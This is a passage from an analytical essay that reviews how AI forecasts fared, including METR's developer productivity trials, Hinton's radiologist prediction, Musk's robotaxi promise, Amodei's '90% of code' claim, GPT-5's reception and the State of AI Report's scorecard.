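METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data are an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to completion time in either group.

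Both figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

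*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data to estimate how much this selection could matter. Under assumptions chosen to favour large effects, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%, close to what the developers had forecast a year earlier. Their forecast was wrong for the tools they had in early 2025, but may have been roughly right for those available at the end of that year.

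Self-reports are much higher. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Their median estimate of the gain in value for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown, was 1.3 times. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the results could both be true. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

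### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) he gave it ten years at most. The first deadline passed in 2021 and the second falls in late 2026.

Radiologists have done well since, earning an average salary of $571,000 in 2025. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400.

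Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was bad, because a student who followed it would have missed a well-paid career in a field that is short of staff. But salaries and staff numbers don't measure how well AI reads scans. AI could become better than radiologists at reading scans and hospitals could still need more radiologists, because they also carry out procedures, or because cheaper scans lead doctors to order more. Hinton's defence is therefore partly fair, but he concedes a lot by saying he was "wrong on timing", because his forecast was mostly about timing.

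### A million robotaxis

In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He was counting cars that customers already owned or would soon buy, which a software update was supposed to make driverless. He acknowledged that regulators would not approve them everywhere.

Tesla had no robotaxis in service by the end of 2020. It started a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to supervise. At the event where he made the forecast, Musk had also said that he was sometimes late but got things done.

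Driverless taxis did exist by Musk's deadline. In October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering the general public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area. Musk was much too optimistic about how soon cars that could handle a few carefully mapped suburbs would be able to drive almost anywhere.

### Ninety per cent of the code

When asked about AI and jobs on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure.

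He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code produced anywhere, and on that reading he was badly wrong. Ten months later, in January 2026, the figure was about 30% at Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

Amodei may have meant only code at Anthropic, which is a more charitable reading of his forecast. In October 2025 he claimed that the forecast had come true there, then added that it was true "on many teams", not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI was writing about half of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were included.

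Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company calls this a conservative measure, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the code not credited to Claude includes code that other programs generated automatically. Its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experiments.

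Amodei's forecast failed by its deadline on the most natural measure, but a prediction of 10% for that autumn would have missed by just as much. Redwood Research reads his words as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which makes the miss worth about 1.5 bits of surprise, slightly less than GPT-4's MMLU score was for Steinhardt. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returns to the quotation, which its writer had saved for a year, expecting to laugh at it. He decided instead that Amodei wasn't exactly right but that his main fault was being too glib.

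Amodei judges his own forecasts more favourably. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is too wide for a forecast about the next six months, though it may be reasonable for one about the next decade.

Even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers don't become ten times as productive. Anthropic says its engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Kwa (2026) estimates how much this raises their output. He assumes that a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, so output = √(code × other work). If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a very rough estimate from METR's first trial, the true increase in code is 4.4-fold and output about doubles.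 Kwa's best guess is 2.5 times. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and his method assumes that researchers don't waste time on code they just enjoy producing.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. In 2024 Sam Altman had told an audience at Stanford that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. At the launch he compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. He didn't predict a score for it, so his claims can't be checked the way a benchmark forecast can.

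Many users were disappointed with GPT-5, and Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Some of the anger had little to do with the model's abilities. OpenAI had withdrawn an older model that people were attached to, and a fault on the first day often sent questions to a weaker version of GPT-5. Altman admitted that the company had handled parts of the launch badly.

Yet GPT-5's time horizon on METR's original tasks was above the seven-month trend and about level with the faster trend fitted to 2024 models. By this measure, progress was continuing as before in the month when many people took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling.

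The likely reason is that they were hoping for another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released several models in between, including o3, which was less than four months old and already had a horizon of 1.6 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore a small step for someone who had been using o3, though it would have been a huge improvement for someone who had used nothing since GPT-4. As with the surprise at GPT-4, most of the evidence of what people expected comes from what they said afterwards.

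### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The cases above are a poor sample because they are famous. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a more systematic one. Each edition contains at most ten or so predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them.

It counts 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The latest batch had the lowest share of full hits, at two out of ten.

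The writers grade their own predictions and admit that this is a reason to be suspicious of the partial hits, though they publish their reason for every verdict. The report gives no probabilities, so we can't tell whether 48% is good. The writers say they prefer to predict unlikely events, and someone who gave each of those a 40% chance would have been too cautious.

Many of the predictions are about business and policy. Up to the 2024 edition, predictions about research were right 63% of the time, counting half credit, and predictions about investment and geopolitics were right 38% of the time, though there were only four of each. The writers say they mostly missed on timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2024, but say that spending has since passed that level.

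### What the misses have in common

Most of these forecasts predicted that something would happen by a certain date, so they could fail only by expecting too much. If Musk had made no promise in 2019, nobody would now criticise him for failing to predict Waymo's service. A forecast of a test score, by contrast, can be too high or too low. This partly explains why benchmark contests have produced so many underestimates while the best-known failed promises are nearly all overestimates.

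These forecasts also expected too much partly because most of them were about work, which involves more than the task that AI has learned to do. In METR's first trial, AI agents could often write the core of a fix but left out the tests or documentation that the project required. Those fixes would have passed a benchmark that only checks whether the code runs.

The same problem appears on a larger scale. In a study of 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that AI made coding more productive, but firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, code review was the obstacle. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck at the company too.

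But people sometimes expect too little of AI in use. Far more people used ChatGPT than OpenAI's staff expected, and AI companies earned about twice the revenue that the AI Digest respondents guessed. The State of AI Report scored highest, at 75%, on its predictions about products, adoption and what companies would do. Perhaps the difference is that customers will pay for a tool that does part of a job, whereas a tool that replaces a radiologist or a driver must do nearly all of the job.

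Commercial interest is also only a partial explanation. Musk, Altman and Amodei all had products to sell, and none of them gave a rule for judging whether his forecast was right. But the economists who forecast the result of METR's trial were mostly academics and PhD students, and they were as wrong as the machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at AI companies. Both groups were offered money for accuracy, but neither had results from a similar trial to draw on, because nobody had run one by early 2025.

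People remember forecasts selectively, which makes the track record harder to judge. Someone on an internet forum asked whether anyone knew of any AI-related predictions by Hinton, and could name only the one about radiologists. Hinton also used to think that machines smarter than people were decades away, but he had changed his mind by 2023. Critics of AI hype usually quote the radiology forecast, which suggests that experts expect too much of AI, while people worried about AI usually quote the other, which suggests that experts expect too little.
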